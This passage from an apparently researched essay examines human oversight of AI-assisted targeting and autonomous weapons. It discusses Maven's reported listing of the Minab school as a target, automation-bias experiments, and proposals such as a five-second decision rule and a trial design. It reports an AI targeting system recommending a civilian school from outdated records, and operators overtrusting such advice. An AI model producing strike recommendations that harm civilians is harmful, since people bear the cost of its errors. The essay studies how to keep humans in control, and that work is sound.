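It is also well established that American forces used AI in choosing targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer on the Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how to strike it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

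Most public information about how the school became a target comes from unnamed sources. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the initial inquiry pointed to a US strike and probably an intelligence error. Bloomberg's sources, quoted by EconoTimes, said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the attack. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed because the military's systems were not connected.

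Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) repeats a more serious allegation from CNN, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was out of date. The report is second-hand and Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so the claim should count as an allegation until the inquiry's findings are published.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who think the software is blamed too much. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information placed a school there. But reviewers who had only the old record, and did not compare old images with new ones, had little reason to doubt the target. If that is right, another hour with the same file would probably have changed nothing. They needed information that did not depend on the mistaken record.

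The missiles at Minab were aimed at a particular building, so the attack was not made under a standing authorisation. Because a school does not move, it is the kind of target that people can verify most thoroughly beforehand. The reported failure therefore suggests that early decisions are not necessarily careful, even when there is time to check.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias would explain much of this behaviour, but accidents and leaks are a poor way to measure it. In the best-known experiment on it in a security setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and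 the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The study is now mainly a baseline, because far fewer people today have no experience of AI.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, with 558 people in total, on a decision closer to approving a strike. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

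The task was deliberately so hard that participants had good reason to doubt their own memory, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. An operator with a clear picture of a lorry has better information. Even so, the results count against the popular remedy of making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because these participants had already done that.

Two studies tested doctors on work they knew. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in 7 per cent of cases its bad advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. ARI is therefore too confident that bias grows as decision time shrinks.

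Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, so training does not reliably stop people from being misled by wrong advice.

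None of the four experiments tested soldiers acting under orders, with comrades in danger and a target that might escape. Military training could make operators more sceptical, or more obedient, as it did with the Patriot crew. The figures come from quite different tasks, so they don't predict how many lorries an operator would let a drone destroy. But they make it unsafe to assume that an operator will catch most of a machine's mistakes.

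### People who did stop

Some operators have rejected a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, which it was. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could not have ordered a counter-attack, but a report that the launches were real would have gone to people who could. His reasons for doubting the warning came from outside the system. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

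Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes a different kind of restraint in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team with some goats, and the soldiers realised she was reporting their position by radio. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody suggested it. A weapon with accurate sensors and an order to attack enemy scouts might have killed her without any technical error.

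The Patriot board's finding shows that a person can also help by waiting. If the Tornado had really been a missile, the Patriot crew could have died because they waited. The operator of the launcher patrol would usually risk only losing the target, and so can wait longer.

A commander on the spot can still authorise fire on the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. No AI was involved. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, which matched reports of enemy movement from snipers with powerful scopes and from a machine-gun team. Ramos authorised the snipers and the machine-gun team to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

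Ramos nonetheless wants people to keep making such decisions in close combat on the ground. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but that software cannot judge what a figure in a window intends. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. That concession matters for the patrol because it hunts vehicles on roads, which are less empty than the open ocean but less crowded than a street full of people.

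### Five seconds and other remedies

In *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, ARI asks the US Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and some defensive systems would be exempt because any delay would defeat their purpose. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, that their awareness improves considerably up to about seven seconds, and that extra time helps less after that.

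Part of the evidence is a driving study by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in which 34 people watched animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the cars' positions and speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to between 7 and 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. If that is a fair guide to weapons, five seconds is too short to take in the scene, let alone to decide whether someone in it should die. ARI also writes that at ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule.

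The proposal would not have changed the cases that make it seem necessary. The Tornado crew had about twelve times the minimum time, and the officer who described using Lavender took four times the minimum. At Minab, the people checking the target reportedly lacked the right information, which more time would not have given them. Patriot might well fall under the exemption for defensive systems. ARI acknowledges that time is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, a display that gives the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

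The rule would be more useful for shifting the burden of proof, because somebody would have to justify removing the human. The launcher patrol has no operator who could be given five seconds, so its commander would need a waiver and Congress would hear about it.

ARI's other proposal deals with errors that start before the operator sees anything. Before the Pentagon bought an AI system, the maker would have to document its training data, test conditions, known failures, and unsuitable uses. ARI's example is Project Maven's image recognition, whose training data came mainly from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to monitor refugees in Ukraine, it was not much help until it had new images from there. A similar document for Patriot might have included a warning that its criteria were far too broad for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

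After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be good at finding a forgotten note or comparing two satellite images. But if it checks a target against the same mistaken record used to select it, it will only make the mistake look better supported. People can also provide a separate check. Lawfare describes an earlier Pentagon programme that hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but Bloomberg's sources said that such specialists never assessed the Minab site.

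### Weak approval and careful advance orders

Supporters of standing authorisations can argue that if operators mostly approve what the machine proposes, an army may do better to put its effort into the target profile, the area and the tests. Wood suggests this by contrasting carefully limited weapons with officers who approve whatever a program recommends. The case of Ekelhof's pilot, who pressed the switch without seeing the target, also supports this argument.

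The table quantifies that lesson for the launcher patrol. It uses the earlier figures, in which the target profile matches on average 3.6 launchers and two lorries, and adds a hypothetical operator who rejects half of the lorries but also mistakenly rejects a tenth of the launchers. It ignores the cap of three strikes and assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the sensors'.

| Arrangement | Launchers attacked | Lorries attacked | Share of strikes that hit lorries |
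|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile, no operator | 3.6 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Original profile, operator approves everything | 3.6 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Original profile, operator rejects half the lorries | 3.2 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Second sensor, no operator | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Second sensor, operator rejects half the lorries | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3% |

In this example, careful preparation prevents far more mistakes than a mediocre operator does. Without the second sensor, the operator would have to reject 90 per cent of the lorries to prevent as many. Using both the second sensor and the operator is safest, though it misses a few launchers.

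The more pessimistic reading is that approving each strike and authorising attacks in advance fail for the same reasons. Deciding earlier allows more time for care, but does not ensure that anyone uses it. An army that gives its officers 20 seconds per target because it wants more targets is unlikely to spend weeks testing a profile. Patriot's designers had years to set its criteria and still made them too broad. The mistaken record of the Minab school had gone uncorrected for years before there was any time pressure.

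The evidence suggests that approving each strike tends to give armies little control in practice, but that it could give them more. The two methods should be compared when used with equal care, so it would be unfair to compare a well-tested standing authorisation with a tired officer clicking through a list, or an attentive operator with a commander who never asked about lorries. In the approvals that failed, the Patriot crew could not see enough of the sky, the officers who described Lavender had neither the time nor any duty to look at the underlying evidence, and the reviewers of the Minab target seem to have had a file containing errors. An operator with a clear live picture, several minutes and permission to let a launcher go would be in a much better position.

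Such an operator can also respond to events nobody planned for, like a family stopping beside a real launcher. The weakness of approval is therefore a good reason to prepare the order properly, but it doesn't justify removing the operator when the communications link works.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. These figures do not settle whether approving or supervising each strike gives more control. Both the systems and the analysts' tools have changed since then and, more importantly, the figures measure people and machines working separately. An analyst reviewing Maven's suggestions could be more accurate than either alone or, if the analyst simply agrees with them, no more accurate than Maven.

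A useful trial would test drones on the same vehicles, in the same traffic and weather, under each arrangement: an advance order alone, approval of each strike, supervision with a veto, and an advance order combined with approval. It would count the civilians and civilian vehicles hit and the launchers missed. It would also record how often operators corrected the machine and how often they overruled it when it was right, because an operator could avoid hitting civilians simply by rejecting every strike.

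Each arrangement should get the same staff time. If four operators spend three days watching screens, the team preparing the advance order should have as many hours to test the profile and count traffic. The trial should also include events that the planners do not know about beforehand, such as a ceasefire on the second day, a surrendering crew or a road that fills with refugees. Otherwise it would favour the advance order, because a commander could have planned for everything that happened.

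Researchers would need about 750 simulated strikes under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 6 and 3 per cent of strikes hitting lorries. They would also need operators who were as bored, tired or frightened as operators on real missions. An army could get part of the answer during ordinary training by mixing pictures of known lorries with those of suspected launchers and recording how many lorries each operator approved.

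Evidence from real wars is harder to use because a wrong strike leaves wreckage, while one that somebody rightly called off may leave no trace. Armies would have to log cancelled strikes as carefully as wrong ones, along with what the software recommended and what the operator saw. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States was far from doing so in 2024. After a senior official praised AI's help in finding targets for strikes in Iraq, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.
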